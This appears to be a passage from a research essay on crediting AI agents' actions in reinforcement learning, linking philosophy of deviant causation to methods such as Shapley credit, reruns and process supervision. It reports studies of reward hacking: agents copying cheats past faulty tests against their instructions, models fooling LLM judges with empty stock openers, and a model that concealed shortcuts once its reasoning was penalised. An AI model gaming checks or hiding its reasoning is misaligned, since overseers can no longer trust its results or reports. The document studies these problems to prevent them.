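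On Butlin's account, language models that only learn to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs in training do not affect their later inputs. RLVR seems to change this, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. Butlin also holds that a system still acts after its training ends, since its outputs still result from that training.

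His account also explains how a regular pass can be a success by one standard and a failure by another. When learning preserves a feature because of some effect, producing that effect is the feature's function. Training preserved the fake code because it got answers past the verifier, so on this view that is its function. A model that passes this way does what training shaped it to do, so its pass is not accidental, but it still fails by the standard of its designers, who wanted correct sums.

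This supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. When the model passes regularly, its success is not luck, but it does not follow that the model intends to pass that way. Butlin says his account of goals does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that beings incapable of intentional action may still be agents.

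Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, allows that systems have something closer to a plan when they use a model of their environment to search ahead before acting. He thinks we can reasonably say that these systems act for reasons. A policy that goes straight from situation to action does not search ahead.

Coding agents are harder to classify because they often write out a plan. Suppose training produced an agent that always writes that it must fix how the program reads dates, but its edits always work because they bypass a faulty leap-year function. If the written plan guides the edits, the agent resembles the gunman who never learns about the pigs, because it succeeds regularly but not in the way it planned. If the plan is only words that accompany a habit, the mismatch between the plan and the edits does not make the successes deviant.

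### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up a method from each other without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed, so an agent could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and report a task they could not complete.

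Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's code from the previous round. An automatic check had labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The same cheat spread less when the file recorded that the check had rejected it, but cheating was still far more common than among agents working alone. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat used it.

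Vaid considers two explanations. Agents might treat the accepted label as permission, which would explain why it mattered so much and why they often mentioned it in their written reasoning. One sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty file without that sentence. Agents might also learn a working method from the file, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Both explanations seem to apply.

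Neither explanation involves reinforcement, since the models' weights never changed. The spread also does not depend on accidental success. These agents had read the rule, had seen how a teammate got past the test and wrote their own code to do the same. Like the gunman who has found out about the pigs, they made the cheat part of their method from the first attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The habit depended on what agents could remember. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70% cheated on it if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

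Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of fault, so the results don't show how often cheating would start by itself in ordinary work. Vaid also leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting changes if developers used them as training data. The cheat would then spread in both ways, with agents copying it from each other and training reinforcing it.

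## Crediting the actions that made the difference

Outcome reward can reinforce an accident or a cheat because it credits everything the agent did on the way to a pass. Process-sensitive credit also depends on how the agent reached the result. One family of methods credits an action according to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The skill-and-luck example shows how the methods differ. In it, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the win or to a branch where a coin flip does.

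### The advantage of an action

The simplest measure is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average return after the agent takes action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average return when it acts there as it usually does. REINFORCE credits an action with the return minus a baseline, which is a noisy estimate, from a single episode, of the advantage Q(s, a) − V(s).

An agent that acts at random wins half the time on either branch. On the skill branch, choosing A as the last action always wins, so the advantage of A is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the advantage of B is −0.5. On the luck branch, A and B both have an advantage of zero, which is right, since neither affects the coin. The first action also has an advantage of zero until the agent learns to choose A more often on the skill branch.

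The advantage is an average over everything that could happen next, so it doesn't measure what an action did in one particular episode. The agent also has to learn Q from experience, which may take many episodes if the returns are noisy.

### How much likelier was this action, given the result?

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the question. They start from the result and work out how probable it is that the agent took a given action. If π(a | s) is the action's usual probability and h(a | s, z) is its probability among episodes that ended with return z, then:

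credit = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) × z

Suppose an agent takes an action in 20% of its attempts, but in 40% of its successful ones. With a return of 1, the credit is 1 − 0.2/0.4 = +0.5. The credit would be zero if the action were equally common in both, and negative if it were rarer among the successes. When the reward is 1 or 0, exact imitation of successes multiplies an action's probability by h/π, here 0.4/0.2, as in Russo's proof.

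On the skill branch, every win ends in A, so h is 1 and A gets credit of 1 − 0.5/1 = +0.5. On the luck branch, wins end in A and B equally often, so the last action gets no credit. The first action also gets no credit, because wins come equally often from both branches.

The formula multiplies by the return, so the agent learns nothing from a failed episode, where the return is 0. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the credits still average out to the advantage, assuming every action has some chance of producing each return. B on the skill branch breaks this assumption because it never wins, so its credit averages 0 instead of its advantage of −0.5.

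The agent also has to learn h, which changes whenever the policy does. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) tested a version that uses later states instead of the return. On small tasks, the learned estimates tended to lag behind the changing policy. When Schubert supplied the exact probabilities, the method clearly beat the standard method on every task.

### Subtracting the luck

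In the football example, Alice's team won because of Megan, whose skill Alice could not have known beforehand. Mesnard and colleagues propose putting such later information into the baseline. They call the method counterfactual credit assignment:

credit = G − V(s, Φ)

G is the return, Φ is the later information and V(s, Φ) is the average return given both the situation and that information. Suppose teams with Megan win 90% of their games. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their average return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Alice's credit for the win then falls from 1 to 0.2.

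The later information, Φ, must not depend on the action. If Φ included the final score, the baseline would always equal the return and no action would get any credit. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when Φ is independent of the action in the given situation, the average update is the same as REINFORCE's and the credits are no noisier. A designer can choose Φ, for instance by including what an opponent in a video game could see, or a neural network can learn it under this constraint.

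On the luck branch, the method can use the coin's result to judge the last action. After a winning toss, the baseline is 1, so the last action gets zero credit. But the method can't use the toss to judge the first action, because the agent sees a toss only if it chose the luck branch, and information about the toss would reveal that choice. Without that information, the first action gets +0.5 for a win on either branch.

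### Dividing the credit between actions

Li and colleagues, who published their method in July 2026, begin with four requirements:

- Causal admissibility: an action that did not cause the result gets zero credit.
- Causal power: an action that did cause the result gets credit other than zero.
- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives were more probable gets more. An agent therefore gets little credit for doing what it would have done anyway.
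- Causal effect scaling: given the same alternatives, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

To meet them, they replay the finished episode in a simulator with some actions replaced by actions from a baseline policy, which can be the agent's own. The simulator reuses the original chance events as long as the replay matches the episode, and draws new ones where it departs. Let Y be the original return and Y_Z the return when the actions in the set Z have been replaced. The loss from replacing them is f(Z) = Y − Y_Z. An action's credit is then:

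φₜ = average, over all orders of replacement, of f(Z and action t) − f(Z)

Here Z is the set of actions replaced before action t in a given order. Each credit is a Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. The credits add up to the difference between the original return and the return with every action replaced.

Suppose an agent wins on the skill branch and the baseline acts at random. Replacing the first action with a random one leaves the agent on the skill branch half the time, where its last action, A, still wins, and otherwise sends it to the coin. The average return falls from 1 to 0.75. Replacing the last action too lowers it to 0.5. In the other order, replacing the last action lowers the average return by 0.5, and then replacing the first doesn't change it. Averaging over the two orders gives the first action a credit of +0.125 (the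 mean of 0.25 and 0) and the last action +0.375 (the mean of 0.25 and 0.5).

In a lucky win, replacing the last action changes nothing, so it gets zero. Replacing the first costs 0.25 in either order. These are the credits that the exact formulas give in a winning episode:

| Method | First action, skill branch | Last action, skill branch | First action, luck branch | Last action, luck branch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
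| REINFORCE with an average baseline | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Advantage | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindsight | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, using the coin | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | +0.125 | +0.375 | +0.25 | 0 |

Li and colleagues object that hindsight methods judge each action in isolation and so miss what several actions achieve together. The skilled win needed both the right branch and the right last action, yet the hindsight formula gives no credit to the first action, which chose the branch. They report that only their method gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. In the table, however, the first action gets more credit for a single win on the luck branch than for one on the skill branch. Their claim holds if we average over both results of the coin, because a loss on the luck branch gives the first action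 −0.25, which brings that branch's average to zero.

They also report that, of the methods they tested, only the advantage and their own method gave zero credit to the last action on the luck branch. The exact hindsight and counterfactual formulas also give zero there, so the errors probably come from having to learn the quantities in those formulas, or from what the agent can observe. In the 100-step version of the task, both branches end in what looks like the same state, so a hindsight method that relies on the final state can't distinguish them.

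In their simulation, the last action gets zero credit for a lucky win because the coin on the luck branch lands long before it. If the coin landed afterwards, each replay with a different last action would toss it again, and the original last action would get some credit.

Li and colleagues say they have proved that their credits meet all four requirements, but their proof of causal power has a gap because it assumes that an action's contributions in different orders can't cancel. Suppose the agent wins if its two choices match, its policy always picks right and the baseline always picks left. Switching the first choice from left to right turns a win into a loss if the second is still left, but turns a loss into a win if the second has already been switched. These contributions of −1 and +1 cancel, so the first choice gets zero credit even though it affected the outcome.

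### Results on small tasks

All of these experiments used small tabular tasks, with few enough situations to list. In one, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward was very noisy. The Shapley method learned the task in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

In another task, the agent had to make the correct move at every step of a chain to earn the full reward, but could stop at any point for at most half as much. Each run began with one perfect episode in memory. Li and colleagues combined their credits with a rule for replaying the most important stretches of past episodes, and the combination was the only method that worked on chains longer than 10 steps. It got worse on the longest chains, and it failed without the replay rule. It needed 16 simulated replays per episode, so it used fewer episodes than the other methods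 but not less simulation in total.

They also calculated credits for a 13-step route through a small grid, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The credits depended on the baseline. Every step got similar credit against a baseline that moves at random, since one wrong step could ruin the route. When the baseline already walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the credit went to the key, the door and the walking in the first room, and the steps after the door got almost nothing.

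### Why dependence is not enough

The victim in Davidson's wild pigs case would have lived if the gunman had not fired, so every method above would credit the shot with the death. According to Li and colleagues, the main definitions of causation require this kind of dependence, but it is also very common. Weslake, in *Proportionality, Contrast and Explanation*, points out that if dependence is enough for causation, and failures to act can be causes, every event has many more causes than common sense recognises.

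The accidental repair of the date program has the same problem. Suppose the agent usually passes a quarter of the time from the point where it has read the code. Suppose also that the sound correction and the accidental rewrite both always pass once the agent has made them. Then each has the same advantage:

1 − 0.25 = +0.75

The hindsight formula gives the same figure for a deviant success as for a sound one. Counterfactual credit would stop the agent from listing the project's files twice, but it would still reward both kinds of success equally.

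This way of assigning credit also rewards false passes. Mesnard and colleagues and Li and colleagues each prove that their credits change the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE on average. This helps when the reward measures the right thing, because the agent learns the same behavior in fewer episodes. With the broken test, the agent takes fewer episodes to learn to print the dates.

### What the philosophers add

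The missing element is sensitivity, meaning that the result would have varied with the agent's actions across a range of circumstances. If the gunman had aimed at a tree, the noise would still have sent the pigs towards the victim, whereas a marksman's aim does determine who dies. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, uses "sensitive" for almost the opposite, a dependence that a small change in background conditions would break.

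Christopher Peacocke proposed a condition like this in 1979. The agent's intention must explain the movement in detail, so that a slightly different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The unnerved climber doesn't meet this condition, because nerves loosen the hands in much the same way whatever the climber intended. The condition is harder to defend when a second person is part of the causal chain. If a scientist reads a paralysed patient's intentions and stimulates the muscles to match, the movements follow the intentions perfectly, but it is doubtful that they are the patient's own actions.

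John Bishop added that the agent must keep control throughout the movement, and that any feedback used to correct it must go to the agent's brain, not someone else's, which excludes the scientist. But it is hard to say why corrections by an implanted device could count as the patient's when the same corrections by a cooperative person could not.

McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* uses proportionality, the idea that we should describe a cause with no more and no less detail than the effect required. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, the cause of its pecking at a scarlet triangle is that the triangle was red, not that it was scarlet. McDonnell argues that any thought of harming someone would have made the climber nervous, so it was a "fragile fluke" that this one was about letting go of a rope. By similar reasoning, the cause of the stampede was the gunman's loud noise, not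 his aim.

McDonnell raises an objection to the general principle that causes must be proportional to their effects. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell replies that a theory of action can require proportionality without deciding whether all causes must meet it. But someone who poisons a victim with hemlock surely kills intentionally, so the requirement must allow some detail that made no difference to the outcome.

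Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that both of Davidson's cases are simply failures of control. He borrows the idea of guidance from Harry Frankfurt, whose example is a driver coasting downhill. Even if the driver never touches the wheel, he is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to step in if something goes wrong. The gunman has no such control over the pigs.

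Di Nucci thinks that a match between the result and the agent's plan can't replace the agent's guidance. Suppose a gunman's bullet veers off course, and an invisible superhero steers it to exactly the spot the gunman had planned. The result matches the plan, but the gunman did not control the shot. Making the plan more detailed doesn't help, since we can always think of another accident that fits the new plan.

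One objection is that a killer who deliberately sets off a stampede can't steer the pigs, yet seems to kill intentionally. Di Nucci replies that someone who thinks a plan is unlikely to work does not intend the result, just as a first-time golfer does not intentionally hit a hole-in-one. This reply doesn't cover a killer who knows the herd well and correctly expects the plan to work.

### Control as a success rate

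Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, makes these ideas measurable. Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings wildly and hits a home run. To find out how much control he had, we keep his intention fixed and vary the rest. The ball might arrive slightly faster or an inch higher, or his muscles might be a little more tired. His degree of control is the share of these cases in which he succeeds.

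How much control a person has depends on what counts as success. In another of Shepherd's examples, a darts player aims for the bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times. The set of circumstances also has to be large and well chosen. Shepherd doubts that a person has a total amount of control apart from a particular aim and a particular set of circumstances.

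People seem to judge responsibility in a similar way. In three experiments, reported in *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) varied how many background circumstances would allow an action to bring about its effect. Participants judged the agent more responsible when the action would have worked in more circumstances.

### Rerunning an episode under variation

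In practice, we can use the same idea to assign credit to AI agents by rerunning an episode with changes and crediting it with the share of reruns that succeed. But if every rerun starts from the beginning, we learn only how good the policy is at the task. The sound repair and the accident came from the same policy on the same task, so they would get the same score on average. To judge an episode, we have to keep part of it fixed, as Shepherd keeps the intention fixed.

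For the date program, we could keep the agent's diagnosis and vary three things. With fresh randomness, the agent resumes from its diagnosis ten times and writes a new edit each time. With a changed environment, we run the tests on the original finished program on ten machines set to different time zones. With altered inputs, we run the tests with ten other pairs of dates on either side of the end of February 2100. Suppose the results are as follows:

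| Episode | Fresh edits that pass | Machines on which it passes | New dates that pass | Average share | Lowest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound repair | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Accident | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Quirk | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.77 | 0.4 |
| Broken check | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.73 | 0.2 |

Each fault shows up under only one kind of variation. The accidental rewrite works on any machine and for any date, so its fault shows up only when the edit varies. An agent that wrongly thinks the program misreads the year 2100 could make many other edits, and most would leave the faulty leap-year function in use. The quirk fails in places where the clocks change. The broken test fails with new dates unless they happen to contain the right number.

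Averaging the three shares hides much of this, because every episode does well on the variations that don't expose it. Using the lowest share separates the sound repair from the rest. But ten reruns give only a rough estimate of each share, and the lowest of the three is often too low by chance, so this method would sometimes penalise sound work.

Unlike the counterfactual methods, this kind of credit changes what the agent learns, because it gives more reward to methods that keep working than to methods that worked once. Sticky actions had a similar effect in Atari games, where they stopped the Brute's memorised sequences from working.

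Keeping the diagnosis fixed also helps weak agents, because an agent that finds the real fault in only one attempt in ten can still get a high score for that attempt. But this works only if the diagnosis guides the edit. If the agent would make the same edit whatever diagnosis it had written, the reruns from a mistaken diagnosis may all pass.

Reruns aren't always possible. Li and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Software in a sealed test environment is easy to copy, but nobody can unsend an email or restore a customer's mood from before a call. Reruns also take computing time. The example used ten new attempts and twenty extra test runs to judge a single episode, and Singh and colleagues found that plain GRPO learned more than a finer method when both had the same amount of computing.

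Someone also has to choose the variations. If nobody thinks of changing the time zone, the quirk scores 0.9 or more on every other variation and looks as good as the sound repair. Variations that are too severe can make a sound repair look bad. For example, a repair that uses the language's standard date tools would fail on a machine without them, even if no user will ever have such a machine. The choice therefore depends on where people will use the program, which the finished episode doesn't show.

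## Grading the steps as well as the result

The agent that repaired the date program by accident decided that the program misread the year 2100, but it never ran the one command that would have shown which year the program had read. A grader could see this in the transcript and withhold credit without rerunning anything. Researchers use "process supervision" for feedback on each step and "outcome supervision" for feedback on the final result alone.

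### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), reports the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome supervision, they sampled many solutions, kept those with the right answer and trained the model to imitate them. For process supervision, the model imitated solutions written by people, or learned from annotators' marks showing the first step with a major mistake in each solution.

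Outcome supervision and imitating people's solutions led to nearly the same share of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. The two methods differed more in what Uesato and colleagues call trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer that have at least one wrong step. The lowest trace error the researchers report for training directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

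These figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The two rates are 2.1% and 0.5% if we count only the errors that both annotators marked, and 22.8% and 7.1% if we count errors that either marked. The starting point also mattered. The model with the 12.4% rate had seen only five worked examples. A model that first imitated people's solutions and was then trained on final answers had a trace error of 3.7% when a second model picked the best of 96 attempts.

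That second model, a reward model, was trained only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Even so, its scores agreed better with the annotators' judgements of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. Perhaps the easiest way to predict a right answer on these problems is to recognise sensible steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may not hold on other data.

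In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A grader trained on step labels picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. But they used the graders only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solving model. Good step labels are also hard to get. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the paper's dataset, are wrong.

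DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 without grading the steps. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the company's researchers thought that automatic checks of maths and code gave enough signal, and that step graders would introduce reward hacking of their own.

### Scoring steps and scoring against a rubric

A process reward model is a language model that scores each step of a solution, given the question and the steps before it. The training program has to combine these scores into one reward. Skywork, one of the models tested in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), estimates the chance of eventual success, so the last step's score becomes the reward. Another, from the Qwen family, is designed to find the first error, so the lowest score becomes the reward. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the first rule gives 0.8 and the second gives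 0.2.

A general step grader lacks information about which mistakes are likely on a particular problem. Mang and colleagues, whose study of miracle steps was discussed earlier, therefore used a separate rubric for each problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, which might require the solver to check that a divisor isn't zero, to prove a rule instead of testing a few cases, or to connect each step to the one before. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to reproduce the scores. This smaller model replaced the check of the final answer in training.

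The errors in solutions with right answers changed as follows:

| Type of error | After training on final answers | After training on rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the solutions got longer. With 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the share of problems for which the model found a right answer with valid reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Accuracy did not fall, since the ordinary pass@1024, which counts right answers regardless of the reasoning, also rose from about 58% to 84%.

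Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so some of the improvement could come from matching Gemini's preferences. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts, found close agreement and saw no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. They concede that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from that of such a strong teacher. The small grader also made mistakes. In a test of how well it detected right answers with faulty reasoning, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were faulty, compared with 98.2% of those it gave zero.

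### Logic checked by a prover

In some subjects a program can check the steps. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles in which the model must decide from given facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Suppose the facts are that every member of a club is over 18 and that Ana is a member, and the question is whether Ana is over 18. The model writes an argument that she is, with a formal proof, then an argument that she isn't, also with a formal proof, and then an argument that the facts don't settle the question. A program called Lean checks both proofs and accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic.

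Each word then gets credit from two sources:

credit of a token = credit for the final answer + λ × credit for the argument that contains the token

The number λ sets the weight of the second part. A model can therefore get credit for a valid proof even if its final answer is wrong, and lose credit for an invalid proof even if its final answer happens to be right.

The complete system beat the strongest rival method by an average of 1.83 points on Qwen3-8B, 6.39 on Qwen3-4B and 5.00 on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of that gain came from parts of the system other than step grading. On Qwen3-8B, translating the puzzles into Lean's language raised accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00% before any reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO on the final answer raised it to 92.70%, and adding credit for each argument brought it to 93.67%. Letting the model repair failed proofs during the test increased it to 96.53%.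 GRPO with random rewards reached 91.94%, another case of a model improving under rewards unrelated to its answers.

When the VeriLogic researchers swapped the credit for the yes and no arguments, accuracy fell to 72.75%. Misplacing the credit for steps can evidently hurt accuracy a lot, though placing it correctly added only about a point here. The researchers measured only final answers, so the experiment can't show how much sounder the reasoning behind the right answers became.

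### Rewarding a guess for the evidence behind it

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a reward that discourages guessing, the simplest way to succeed by luck. In one of the paper's games, an agent has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. The agent writes down which cups it thinks are still possible, then either lifts another cup or gives its answer.

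Under an outcome reward, an agent that says "cup 4" now earns full credit half the time. A judge that has the cylinder's location doesn't help much. If the cylinder is under cup 4, the judge rates the stated belief "cup 4" higher than "cup 2 or cup 4", although only the second fits the evidence.

Sin and colleagues instead use a simulator whose rules are known, so after each step they can calculate the exact probability of every possible answer given what the agent has seen. A search procedure uses these probabilities to work out what an ideal player would do next. The more likely the ideal player would be to take the agent's action, the higher the agent's reward. Lifting cup 2 scores 0 and saying "cup 4" scores −7.42 wherever the cylinder is, so a lucky guess earns no extra reward.

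Across three models and three sets of tasks, this training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points over the untrained models. Training on outcomes lowered it, by 1.0 point with GRPO and 5.1 with PPO. The improvement came from agents more often waiting until they had enough evidence to answer. They did so in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on the three sets of tasks, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than those of the untrained models.

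The reward scores only the agents' actions, not the beliefs they state, although training changes those statements too. When Sin and colleagues rewarded the stated belief instead of the action, accuracy stayed at the untrained level on the training games and fell on the other two sets of tasks. The method also has a narrow range because it needs a simulator that can list every possible answer. Nobody can calculate the exact probability that a bug is in the leap-year function, for example. The trained agents did carry their patience over to simulated kitchens, where no such calculation was available.

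### A second check to get past

The main objection to grading steps is that a step grader is just another verifier. An unsound attempt can pass because the grader checks only a record of the process, and does so by an imperfect standard. Training then rewards whatever passes, as it did with the planted "python" trigger.

Karpathy described such a case in his interview with Patel. He and his colleagues were training a model, using a language model to judge its solutions, when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as certainly correct. The judge's own training had included no such text, so it had not learned to reject it. Karpathy thinks training against a judge like this may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 1,000, because a network with billions of parameters has too many weak points.

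Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and its only task was to judge whether the response matched the answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became stock openings with nothing after them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". When Zhao and colleagues tested ten empty responses of this kind on other judges, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

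This judge was only checking answers, so its failure is more worrying for step grading, where the grader has more text to assess and usually no correct version to compare it with.

Tiwari and colleagues tested step graders directly. They used GRPO to train a small model on 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the Skywork grader, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of right answers never got past 3% to 4%. To find out what the grader was rewarding, they had another model rephrase the solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained model's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was:

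(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

So 43% of the gain came from wording. The other 57% can't have been mostly better reasoning either, given how few answers were right.

With the Qwen grader, the model learned to reply "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop. The sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score was a perfect 1.0. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier searched for strings of tokens that would raise the same grader's scores, and it had withstood that attack. Resistance to a fixed set of attacks evidently did not reliably predict what would happen in training. The test was also hard for any grader, because the small model could solve hardly any AIME problems and so had few sound solutions to learn from, while empty ones were easy to write.

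### Making the grader harder to satisfy

One way to make a grader harder to fool is to train it on examples of bad answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 generated solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all wrong and retrained a judge with them. The retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, which were not in its training data. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) turns the same idea into a game in which one model corrupts correct steps and the grader learns to detect the corruption.

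Karpathy expects retraining to make new tricks harder to find, but he doubts it would ever remove them all. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that supports both points. Retraining a judge on the tokens it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false passes in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse. A new search still found tokens that the retrained judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

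Another reply is to keep the outcome check and let the step grader only take credit away. "Thought Process:" would then earn nothing, because it contains no answer. Recall the model that reasons validly in 30% of its attempts and passes 90% of those, and passes 20% of the rest. Two thirds of its passes have valid reasoning. Suppose we add a step grader that accepts 90% of the valid solutions and 20% of the invalid ones:

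valid: 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.243

invalid: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.028

About 90% of the rewarded attempts now have valid reasoning. If the model learns to write invalid solutions that always satisfy the step grader, the fraction of all attempts that are rewarded despite invalid reasoning rises to 0.14, and the valid share of rewarded attempts drops to 63%. That is slightly worse than having no step grader, because the grader still rejects a tenth of the valid solutions. But every rewarded answer is still correct, so the damage is much smaller than when the step grader is the only source of reward.

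Gupta and Joshi mention a more cautious arrangement that uses the step grader only when every attempt in a group has failed. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the step grader supplied the whole reward. But it doesn't address accidental successes, because a group that contains one is never sent to the step grader.

### When grading changes the record

A step grader can also damage the evidence it relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not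 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This failure differs from "dhdhdhdh" because it can happen even when nothing is wrong with the grader. Even a grader that reads the transcript perfectly won't see a shortcut the model left out. Written reasoning is already an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer, and rewarding or punishing that reasoning can train the model to make it less reliable.

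The problem is less serious when the grader looks at actions. Sin and colleagues' agents gained nothing by misstating which cups were possible, because their reward depended on which cup they lifted. In the date example, the test machine can log every command and edit, and the agent can't leave any out. A grader could therefore look for a command that tested the agent's diagnosis and ignore any claim by the agent to have tested it. An agent could still learn to run such a command for show and ignore the output, and even an accurate log wouldn't settle whether it had used the information.

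### Proofs that carry their own steps

Formal proof avoids much of this problem because a finished proof contains the reasoning that needs checking. Lean checks each step, so a proof can't succeed through two errors that cancel out or an unjustified step that happens to lead to the right place. A finished program doesn't include the reasons it is correct, so a correct program can come from a mistaken diagnosis.

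A model can still find a proof partly by luck. It might try thousands of steps at random until Lean accepts a sequence. The theorem is then as well established as if a mathematician had planned the proof, so the luck matters only to someone who wants to know whether the model can prove the next theorem.

Lean certifies only the formal statement, though, and somebody has to translate the intended problem into that statement. A translator might mistakenly assume a whole number greater than 3 and less than 4. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and a valid proof would establish nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which were proved mechanically. The findings included empty statements like this one, which make scores too high, and unprovable statements, which make them too low. Gupta and Joshi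 also describe a system in which a model translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct.

So a formal proof can still earn a false pass if it proves the wrong statement. The grader has to get only that short statement right, while a reader of an ordinary argument has to get every step right. This is a real advantage in mathematics and logic, but few other tasks have a formal statement. For the date program, the nearest equivalent would be a full definition of the calendar and a proof that the program follows it.

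### The argument from novelty

Another objection is that step grading may punish good work. Reinforcement learning on outcomes lets a model find solutions that, as Karpathy says, a person might never come up with. A step grader learns what good steps look like from people or existing models, so it may mark down a sound but unfamiliar method, and training will then suppress that method. The flight-booking solution that surprised a benchmark's designers shows how easily this can happen.

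When a grader wrongly rejects a sound new method, GRPO trains the model to avoid that method just as the model discovers it. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are sound, three by a familiar method and one by a new one. If the grader accepts all four, each gets a credit of +1. If it rejects the new one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so the familiar attempts get about +1.29 and the new one gets about −0.77.

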